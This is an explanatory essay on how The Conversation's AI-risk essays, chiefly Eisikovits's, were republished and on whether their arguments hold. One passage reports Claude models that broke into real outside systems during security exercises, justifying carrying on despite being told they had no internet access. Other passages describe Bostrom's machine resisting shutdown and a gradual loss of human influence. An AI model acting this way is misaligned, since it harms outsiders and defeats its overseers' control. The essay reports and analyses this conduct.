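# Scientific American's republication of The Conversation essays on AI risk

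## How do essays from The Conversation come to appear in Scientific American?

Scientific American, a US popular science magazine, has reprinted on its website several essays about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) that academics first wrote for The Conversation, a non-profit news site. The essays date from 2017 and 2023, and their writers disagree about what the danger is. In the best known, *AI is an existential threat* (2023), Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued that AI will wear away human judgment rather than destroy humanity.

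Scientific American republishes these essays, which means it runs articles that first appeared in The Conversation and credits the original publisher. Anyone may republish an article from The Conversation for free if they follow its rules. Readers who find Eisikovits's essay in Scientific American would be mostly wrong to assume that the magazine commissioned and checked it.

### The debate of mid-2023

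The 2023 essays assume familiarity with a public debate that was then only a few months old. The AI company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anxiety about AI rose sharply afterwards, and executives and safety researchers began to estimate the probability that AI will cause a large-scale catastrophe, which Eisikovits introduces as "P(doom)".

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, also signed, but Meta's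 leaders did not.

Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. The Center kept the statement short on purpose. It explained in a preamble, quoted by the German broadcaster DW in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up the discussion. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so essayists had to supply these themselves.

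Most of them filled it in with a failure of alignment. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend and act within human values. The worry is that a very capable system that ends up with some other goal may pursue it at people's expense. The Center's press release was about "advanced, future AI systems", but the group also said in it that addressing the harms AI was already causing was crucial.

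### The two publishers

The Conversation says academics write its articles and journalists edit them. The Associated Press distributes the articles to thousands of newsrooms every day. Andrew Jaspan founded The Conversation in Melbourne in March 2011. In October 2014 he led the launch of its US edition, which published Eisikovits.

Philanthropic foundations are The Conversation US's main funders, followed by universities and then individual donors. Its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) gives an annual budget of $6.1 million, a staff of 40 and 82 member institutions. Its tax return, the *FY25 Form 990*, shows revenue of $11.16 million for the year to June 2025. This figure is higher mostly because it includes $5.92 million for two journalism collaborations, on religion and on philanthropy. The Conversation US is their fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives funds on a project's behalf and passes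 much of them on. The academics write without pay, according to *The Conversation*, a page that Lund University in Sweden publishes for its own staff.

Contributors to The Conversation must be academics at accredited institutions who have researched the subject of their article, according to the site's *What we're looking for*. The Canadian edition also accepts doctoral candidates (The Conversation Canada, 2025). Every author in the US edition signs a statement disclosing relevant funding and affiliations.

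The expertise rule is less strict than it sounds for essays on AI risk. Eisikovits directs his university's Applied Ethics Center, which studies how dealing with AI affects people's understanding of themselves. Half of his essay is about that subject, but the other half is about what AI systems can and cannot do, which is a technical question.

Usually an editor finds a topic in the news and approaches a scholar, though scholars can also pitch articles. The two work on the text together. The Conversation publishes nothing until the author has approved both the article and the headline, a promise that The Conversation US (2020) sums up for academics as "Never be misquoted again".

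Scientific American is much older and larger than The Conversation. It dates from 1845, belongs to the research publisher Springer Nature and, by its own figures, reaches more than 20 million people a month. Its copyright terms are stricter than The Conversation's, and anyone who wants to reproduce its articles must first request permission, according to its *Contact Us* page.

### The terms of republication

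The Conversation publishes under the Attribution-NoDerivatives licence, one of the standard copyright licences that the non-profit Creative Commons drafts for others to use. *Attribution-NoDerivatives 4.0 International*, Creative Commons' plain-language summary, explains the two main conditions in the licence's name. Attribution means that anyone who shares the work must credit it, link to the licence and indicate any changes. NoDerivatives means that nobody may distribute a modified version. Commercial use is allowed. Under the full legal text, a licensee may "produce and reproduce, but not Share, Adapted Material", so a newspaper may rewrite an essay internally but may not publish the rewrite.

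The Conversation has its own rules in addition to the licence, some looser and some stricter. Its *Republishing guidelines* for the United States set out roughly the following process for republishers.

1. It credits the authors and their institutions, ideally in the byline, and credits The Conversation with a link to the article or the home page.
2. It leaves the text alone, apart from changes that reflect time, location and editorial style. For any material edit it first obtains the author's approval. Translations need the same approval, because legally a translation is a derivative work.
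3. It checks that it has the right to use the pictures, or drops them, or substitutes its own.
4. It includes a page counter in the online version.

No one has to sign a consent form. The republisher may place the article beside advertisements or behind a paywall, but may not sell it separately or systematically republish everything on the site. These terms have been stable. A July 2026 copy of The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines* (2026), which gives a European contact address, differs only in small ways, such as allowing advertisements without mentioning paywalls.

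The page counter is an invisible one-pixel image with an identification number unique to the article. When a reader opens the reprint, the browser also loads the image, and The Conversation learns which article was opened and on which site. The organisation keeps the page address and browser version, which it uses to exclude bots. It uses the reader's internet address to work out the city, then discards the address. Authors see the totals on a personal dashboard, and Lund University suggests that its researchers cite them in research applications.

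Such counts measure page views and exclude print. In its report for 2025, The Conversation US labels the figure of 119 million "readers", but explains beneath it that people read its articles more than 119 million times, so one person may be counted more than once. The counts do show how much of the reading happens in other outlets. A 2025 article on a recall of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin drew 1.7 million reads in less than a week, over 80 per cent of them through other outlets.

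### Eisikovits's essay in three outlets

The Conversation published the essay on 5 July 2023. Its editors wrote in the subheading that some AI leaders had "stoked fears" of a direct threat to humanity, and that the reality was "less dramatic but perhaps more insidious".

Two days later the business magazine Fortune ran it as *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023). The headline adds that AI "will just make you question your humanity". Fortune kept the text the same and notes at the end that it republished the article under a Creative Commons licence. Inverse, an online magazine, used a third headline, *The Threat of AI is Real*. The author's right to approve a headline seems to cover little beyond The Conversation's own page. The republication guidelines do not mention headlines, and a republisher can perhaps count a new one as editorial style, though Fortune's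 is much more flippant than the essay.

Scientific American republished Eisikovits's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) on 12 July. It kept the original headline but wrote a new subheading, in which the risk is "more philosophical than apocalyptic". The new subheading is closer to the essay's wording than the first and drops the charge against AI leaders. The magazine labels the essay "Opinion" in its listing and states above the text that it is "reprinted with permission from The Conversation". The body matches the original word for word.

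The Creative Commons licence already gives everyone permission to republish the essays, so the phrase "with permission" would be true even if Scientific American had never contacted The Conversation. The magazine may still have its own arrangement, since the licence leaves The Conversation free to offer the same material on separate terms.

Eisikovits's quotation of the Center for AI Safety's statement changes "AI" to "A.I." and adds a comma after "risks". Both changes reappear in Fortune and in Scientific American. They are trivial, and a careful checker might have let them pass, but they are what one would expect if each outlet copied the text without checking the original statement.

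### An essay that changed on the way

Scientific American handled a second essay differently. In *How AI Could Take Over Elections* (2023), the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, both of Harvard University, imagined an AI system called Clogger that manipulates voters one by one. Fortune reprinted the essay on 2 June as *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections*. Scientific American published its version on 7 June. In the note above it, the magazine adds that the writers modified the essay for Scientific American and that it may differ from the original.

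It does differ. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, reprinted the earlier text, so a reader can lay the two side by side. Both versions open with a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, at which Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether organisations could use language models to steer voters. Altman said that the possibility concerned him. Then the versions part:

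- In Route Fifty's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, Fung and Lessig write that "Altman did not elaborate", but that he might have had something like their scenario in mind.
- In Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, the sentence begins "Here's the scenario Altman might have envisioned/had in mind".

An excerpt from Fung and Lessig's *How AI could take over elections* on another site, the Living Library, confirms that Route Fifty has the original wording. The slash in the later version looks like an unresolved choice between two verbs. The revision is also slightly less accurate because it omits that Altman had described no scenario.

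Other changes affect the argument. The Scientific American version omits a passage in which Fung and Lessig predicted that pundits would argue over why one campaign's machine beat the other's while "likely no one would really know". They had also first written that "the temptation" to use such machines would be almost irresistible. In the later version they blamed "competitive pressures", which moves the fault from the campaigners' character to their situation.

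The magazine could publish this version because the guidelines allow material edits if the author approves, and here the authors made the edits themselves. The Creative Commons licence alone would not have been enough, since it bars sharing adapted material.

### Endorsement, fact-checking and peer review

Scientific American ends the election essay with a disclaimer that it is opinion and analysis and that the views are "not necessarily those of Scientific American". The Eisikovits page has no disclaimer, but the listing labels that essay "Opinion", while it files the election essay under "Artificial Intelligence". Either the disclaimer or the "Opinion" label is enough for an attentive reader to see that the views are not the magazine's own. Under the licence, a republisher also may not imply that The Conversation or the author endorses the outlet.

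It is less clear whether Scientific American fact-checks the essays it republishes. In its *Standards and Ethics*, last updated in April 2026, the magazine promises to fact-check "all original and translated articles". A reprint is neither in the ordinary sense, and the policy does not mention reprints. (The 2023 policy may have been different.) The licence also provides no warranty of accuracy, as the publisher offers the material as it stands.

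Any checking therefore probably happened at The Conversation. A profile of the organisation by the Institute for Nonprofit News describes "a rigorous editing and fact-checking process" for every article and quotes the site's then editor, Maria Balinska, who wrote that the site "is not opinion-driven". Balinska added that the site welcomed strong arguments if they rested on evidence that readers could follow up through links, and that authors had to tell readers about opposing arguments. Scientific American thus presented as opinion the same text that The Conversation had presented as evidence-based analysis. Eisikovits's essay is better described as opinion because, although it contains facts, its main claims are a forecast about human abilities and a judgment about which fears deserve attention.

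The Conversation's ordinary essays go through an editor and the author, but not through peer review, in which other specialists examine research before a journal accepts it. The Conversation once used something close to peer review for a separate series that tested politicians' statements. Editors sent each draft to a second academic who did not know the author's name, as Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported. An academic byline in a science magazine can make an essay look like a research finding, but readers should treat these essays as informed commentary.

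There appears to be no public account of how Scientific American selects the essays it reprints. For the opinion articles it commissions, the editors ask for a pitch and a draft, work directly with the writer and warn in the magazine's *Submission Instructions* that "nothing is published as submitted". Eisikovits's essay ran exactly as The Conversation had published it, so it evidently did not go through this process. The Conversation US publishes ten to twelve articles a day, and the magazine's editors have not explained why they picked this one.

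## What did Nir Eisikovits argue, and do his reasons for doubting catastrophe hold?

Much of Eisikovits's short essay is examples, so his argument is easier to test as a list of steps. The steps below roughly summarize the version that Scientific American reprinted.

1. Deepfakes, fraud with cloned voices, and biased algorithms for loans and hiring are big problems, but they have been around for a while and are "hardly cataclysmic".
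2. COVID-19 killed almost 7 million people, and the atomic bombs probably killed more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has done nothing comparable.
3. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to choose goals, plan the subordinate goals that lead to them, and reach critical infrastructure.
4. Existing AI carries out specific tasks. It lacks "multilayer judgment" and has no autonomous access to enough infrastructure.
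5. Therefore AI is nowhere near able to do such damage, and the fears are overblown.
6. People regard judgment, chance encounters and critical thinking as part of what makes them human.
7. People get worse at making judgments when they make fewer of them.
8. Algorithms are taking over everyday judgments, recommendation engines are replacing chance with prediction, and ChatGPT is ending the writing assignments that teach students to think.
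9. Therefore AI in its current form is an existential danger "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense".
10. Talk of cataclysm obscures these subtler costs, so the fears are misdirected as well as overblown.

The argument against catastrophe and the argument about human abilities are independent. Someone could believe both that AI may kill everyone and that it is making loan officers worse at their jobs. The two fears compete only if one draws attention away from the other.

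### The paper clip maximiser

The scenarios that Eisikovits dismisses as science fiction derive from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It needs metal, energy and factories, and it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paper clips. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories.

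Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system can pursue a worthless goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and resist interference, even if it has no malice toward anyone.

Eisikovits tells a tamer version, in which the machine destroys factories and causes car accidents in its search for raw materials. In his other example, an AI system tasked with booking a table at a popular restaurant shuts down mobile networks and traffic lights to keep other diners away. He objects that existing technology could not do any of this. That is a weak reply to Bostrom, who stipulated a machine far beyond existing technology and asked what it would do with a badly chosen goal. The objection works better against anyone who thought in 2023 that ChatGPT was about to become such a machine.

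### Aristotle and the loan officer

Eisikovits had worried about human abilities for years before ChatGPT. In February 2021 he and Dan Feldman published *AI is killing choice and chance* in The Conversation, and the claims about judgment and chance encounters come from that essay. They compared AI with satellite navigation, which means drivers rarely get lost but has weakened their sense of direction. They wrote that algorithms were replacing managers' judgment about whom to hire, which loan to approve and where to send police officers. Recommendation engines predict what people will like from what they enjoyed before, so a person's past may come to limit their options.

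Eisikovits and Feldman gave AI more credit than Eisikovits did in 2023. They granted that a recommendation engine can survey far more options than a person has time for, and that algorithms might one day decide more fairly than people do. They saw bias as a technical fault that engineers could, at least in theory, fix. In an interview, CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of everyday artificial intelligence*, Eisikovits likewise said that bias "can be addressed" but that lost capacity is much harder to address. This explains why the 2023 essay discusses bias so briefly.

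The kind of harm feared also changed between 2021 and 2023, and this change matters more for the evidence. In 2021 the fear was that people who might have developed judgment at work "no longer will", because a machine does the practice tasks. In 2023 Eisikovits wrote that people will "gradually lose the capacity", which is deskilling, the loss of an ability they already had. Evidence about a young manager who never interviews anybody does not settle what happens to a veteran who stops interviewing, or vice versa.

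Eisikovits and Feldman lay the philosophical groundwork in a journal article, "AI and Phronesis", which is listed on *The Ethics of Emerging Technologies*, UMass Boston's page for the work of Eisikovits's centre. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Tsai and Ku, two philosophers in Taipei, describe it as the capacity to make good practical judgments and so fulfil the distinctive function of human beings. They find it convincing that machine learning may undermine this capacity.

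Aristotle held that nobody acquires practical wisdom from a rulebook. A generous person, for example, gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, and what is right depends on what the giver can afford, who is asking and what else the money could do. People become generous by making such decisions repeatedly, much as builders learn by building. On this view, people who let a tool make their small decisions lose the practice they need to make large ones.

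Aristotle also thought that reasoning is the characteristic human activity and that living well means doing it well. A person who hands decisions to a machine therefore loses something even if the machine decides better. This is why Eisikovits can call the loss existential and not just a side effect of convenience.

Aristotle gives the loan officer a reason to keep making judgments, but it is not clear that this reason should persuade a loan applicant. If an algorithm really is fairer than the officer, the officer's continued practice harms the applicants whom the officer wrongly turns down.

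The argument also depends on judgment being a fairly general ability. Most people have never granted a loan, so people at large would lose the capacity only if the damage spread from work to private life, or if film recommendations did real harm on their own. Eisikovits argues for neither in the essay. Studies of skill loss can test such claims, which Aristotle's authority cannot settle.

### Harm so far and the burden of proof

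Eisikovits objects to the Center for AI Safety's statement because it places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The death tolls he cites show that AI has so far been much less harmful than either, but they are weak evidence about the future, since the signatories were worried about systems that nobody had yet built. The same reasoning would have failed for nuclear weapons, one of his own examples, which had killed nobody in war before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

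A sceptic can reasonably reply that by late July 1945 physicists understood the chain reaction and had exploded a test bomb, so they could forecast the damage from a known mechanism. Nobody has demonstrated an equivalent mechanism for extinction by AI, and people who predict something unprecedented ought to supply the evidence. Critics often made this complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles such risks, quotes a Washington Post article that described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and a Nature editorial that called for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

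Surveys do not meet the sceptic's demand. In one that campaigners often cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent. The figure is the researchers' opinion, and they had no past cases from which to calculate it.

But how much evidence is enough depends on what someone proposes to do. A government would need much more than a 5 per cent guess to justify banning AI. Safety research and tests before release are a small burden compared with the possible loss, and a person could reasonably support both while thinking catastrophe unlikely. The lack of past deaths is a reason for caution about confident predictions of doom, but it does not show that the fears are overblown. Eisikovits's case for that depends on his claims about what AI can do.

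### The capability claims in 2026

Those claims fairly described most AI products in July 2023, but they are now out of date. Developers have since built AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions using tools and with little human direction. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agents can recreate complex programs without access to the original code, including some that would take people weeks. Work of this length requires a system to break a goal into many smaller ones and recover when one fails, which Eisikovits said the technology was far from doing.

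His phrase "multilayer judgment" has held up somewhat better. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It was weakest at deciding what matters in a particular case, which is close to what Eisikovits means by judgment. Anthropic has released newer models since.

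A mistake tested the claim about access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence about their surroundings in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly.

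The incidents clearly resemble the restaurant story, since people set a narrow task and the system harmed outsiders while pursuing it. Eisikovits also wrote as if people grant machines their access, whereas these models, once online, obtained some of it themselves. But the task was itself a hacking exercise, so a real break-in was much closer to the instructions than sabotage is to a request for a restaurant table. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents were serious, but they fell far short of control of a power grid.

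Eisikovits's claim about planning is therefore false today, and his claim about access is weaker than it was, but his conclusion has held up better. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on METR's behalf. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

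Eisikovits also gave limited capability as his reason, but that reason may not last. If weakness is what keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as the models improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve fast enough to offset it. Anthropic's own rating for misalignment risk had been "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR returned to the report to examine the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This supports doubts that catastrophe was close in mid-2026, but not the idea that the whole subject is science fiction.

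### Do stories of extinction distract people?

Eisikovits's claim that talk of cataclysm "obscures" subtler costs is partly about psychology, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested a similar claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

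Each experiment had four groups. One read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, each in five headlines with short opening texts. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or the size of their impact. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

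The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one result in Eisikovits's favour came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

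This is evidence against Eisikovits, but not decisive. The immediate harms that worried participants were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, not fading judgment. Talk of extinction may more easily distract people from a harm they barely notice than from one they already fear. Rating scales also let people mark every harm as worrying without choosing between them. Newspaper front pages and legislative timetables have limited room, and a survey cannot show what talk of extinction displaces there.

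Extinction may worry the public less than Eisikovits supposed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They want to mobilise the public and complain that warnings of extinction have failed to do so. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi for a stronger claim, that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. Hoes and Gilardi's data offer slight support for this. In their first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in the third.

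### Two senses of "existential"

Eisikovits's title presents the two worries as alternatives, even if neither displaces the other. It calls AI an existential threat, "just not the way you think". Bostrom defines an existential risk by the scale and permanence of the loss, as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. Eisikovits is interested in the kind of loss, and uses "existential" for what changes how people understand themselves and what it is to be human.

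One event could fit both descriptions. If AI permanently eroded human judgment everywhere, that might well count as drastic damage to humanity's potential, even if nobody died. But Eisikovits expects only that the species will survive its losses and live a poorer life, and he does not say that the losses would be permanent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow route to catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. It argues that ordinary people have some influence, even where they have few formal rights, because institutions need them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people.

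Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, because a company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. The losses also reinforce one another. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies rather than wages has less reason to listen to voters who might want those companies regulated. People may eventually be unable to regain control, even if no machine ever rebels. The argument assumes that AI can replace people almost everywhere and that voters and governments will not act in time, and both assumptions are disputable.

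Eisikovits fears that people will lose the ability to make judgments, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence. People could keep excellent judgment and still lose influence if institutions no longer needed to heed them. The two losses might also make each other worse, since people out of practice at judging would struggle to notice that they were losing control. Hoes and Gilardi likewise note that existential and immediate risks need not exclude each other, and cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. Eisikovits ends his essay with T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", by which he means that the world will go on, diminished. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the gradual loss of human influence as itself a catastrophe.

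### What Eisikovits has written since

Eisikovits does not appear to have publicly revised either half of the essay, and his later work mostly extends the half about human abilities. In February 2026, he and Jacob Burley, a colleague at UMass Boston, wrote that the public debate about AI in universities has focused on cheating, when the greater risk is the erosion of learning. In *The greatest risk of AI in higher education isn't cheating* (Eisikovits and Burley, 2026), they call universities "systems of practice" that depend on a supply of graduate students and young academics. This repeats Aristotle's point about training and, like the 2021 essay, concerns people who never acquire a skill.

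The same essay describes AI differently from the 2023 essay. Eisikovits and Burley expect AI to automate more of the research cycle, and they mention robotic laboratories that run continuously and choose new tests based on earlier results. Such a laboratory is far from a paper clip maximiser, but it does more than carry out a single task on request.

Eisikovits also argues, in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, which was online by February 2025, that people still have time to change course on AI. He points to smartphones in American schools, which seemed a permanent part of childhood until evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health emerged and school districts began to ban them. He thinks a similar mistake with AI could have larger consequences for society.

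UMass Boston lists two further works on narrower subjects. One is a 2026 journal article with Cody Turner on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. The other is an undated white paper with Alan Zebek on autonomous weapons and the war in Ukraine, a use of AI that the 2023 essay does not mention.

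## Does relying on AI weaken judgment, chance discovery and critical thinking?

Eisikovits's claims about judgment, chance and critical thinking are partly empirical, but he supported them with examples rather than measurements. Researchers have since tested the claims about judgment and thinking on doctors, programmers, Go players and students.

### What a good test needs

Researchers learn little about people's own ability by measuring how well people work with AI. To measure that ability, researchers have to take the AI away before testing them.

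A good test also needs a comparison group that did the same work over the same period without AI. Performance changes for other reasons, such as workload, season and practice, and without a comparison group those changes look like effects of AI.

The test must also suit the kind of harm. To detect deskilling, a researcher needs measurements of experts' skill from before they used AI. To detect failure to acquire a skill, a researcher needs to compare learners who trained with and without AI, because the AI group may have improved and still have learned less than it would have otherwise. An expert might recover a lost skill with some practice, but a profession that stops training beginners eventually runs out of experts.

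Finally, Eisikovits wrote about a gradual loss, and most of the experiments last an hour or less.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a program for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any loss of skill would be a loss of skill they already had.

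Before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, which is about 21 per cent of the original rate. A reader who mistakes the 21 per cent for percentage points will think the effect more than three times as large as it was. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the absolute fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

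The study was observational. Doctors were not assigned to work with or without AI, and every centre adopted the program, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and different patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

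Detection was also only 25.3 per cent on examinations with the AI switched on, lower than before the program was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. In randomised trials such programs raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so one might have expected a higher rate. Either the program helped less in ordinary practice or something else lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

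The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it, but a Norwegian trial has since provided some. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the figures below can be compared within a row but not between rows.

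| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small loss is possible, but a loss as large as the Polish one (0.69) is unlikely, at least on this measure.

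The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. By the last phase, they had been in the study for about two years on average, so ordinary learning may have hidden some harm. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six.

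Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two main studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps people pay less attention while they are used to a machine's help and recover when that help is removed. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a lapse in attention is not the lost capacity that Eisikovits described. Spotting a polyp also depends mostly on vigilance and trained perception, and involves much less weighing of particulars than deciding whom to hire.

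### Programmers who did not learn

The evidence is clearer for people new to a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, got a chatbot that could write the complete solution. The others had the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

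The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 per cent, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme, so the finding goes against the company's commercial interest.

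The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check programs written by AI. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, against one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how those programmers learned.

Most of the participants had at least four years' experience, so these were people with plenty of related skills who failed to learn a new one. The result does not show that they became worse programmers. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from AI agents, which need less human participation than a chatbot, but they did not test this.

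### Go players who improved

The board game Go offers the best counterexample to Eisikovits's argument. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became widely available soon afterwards. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used another program, KataGo, to estimate how much the move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best alternative. The quality of players' decisions changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

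Players might simply have memorised the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
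- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence is no help. Those replies had also improved.

*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises research on Go, describes Go players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the Korean army. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This comparison is useful because comparing players only before and after the programs arrived cannot rule out other causes.

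Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far a single move can affect several parts of the board at once. They found that professionals now play more entangled positions than they used to. But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. More complex play is not necessarily better, and human error rates still climb as the fights accumulate.

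Unlike most office workers, Go professionals study with AI and then perform without it, against opponents who exploit their mistakes within the hour. A loan officer who accepts a program's score may wait years to find out whether the borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The Go results show that access to a superior machine need not weaken judgment, but they don't cover people who let the machine decide.

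*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that professional Go players seemed to benefit from observing a program's reasoning, but gained little from observing its moves alone.

### Chance discovery

Eisikovits's claim about chance concerns what people come across, so tests of skill cannot settle it. To test it, a researcher would have to give some people a personalised feed and others an impersonal one, such as a plain list of new releases, and compare what each group found.

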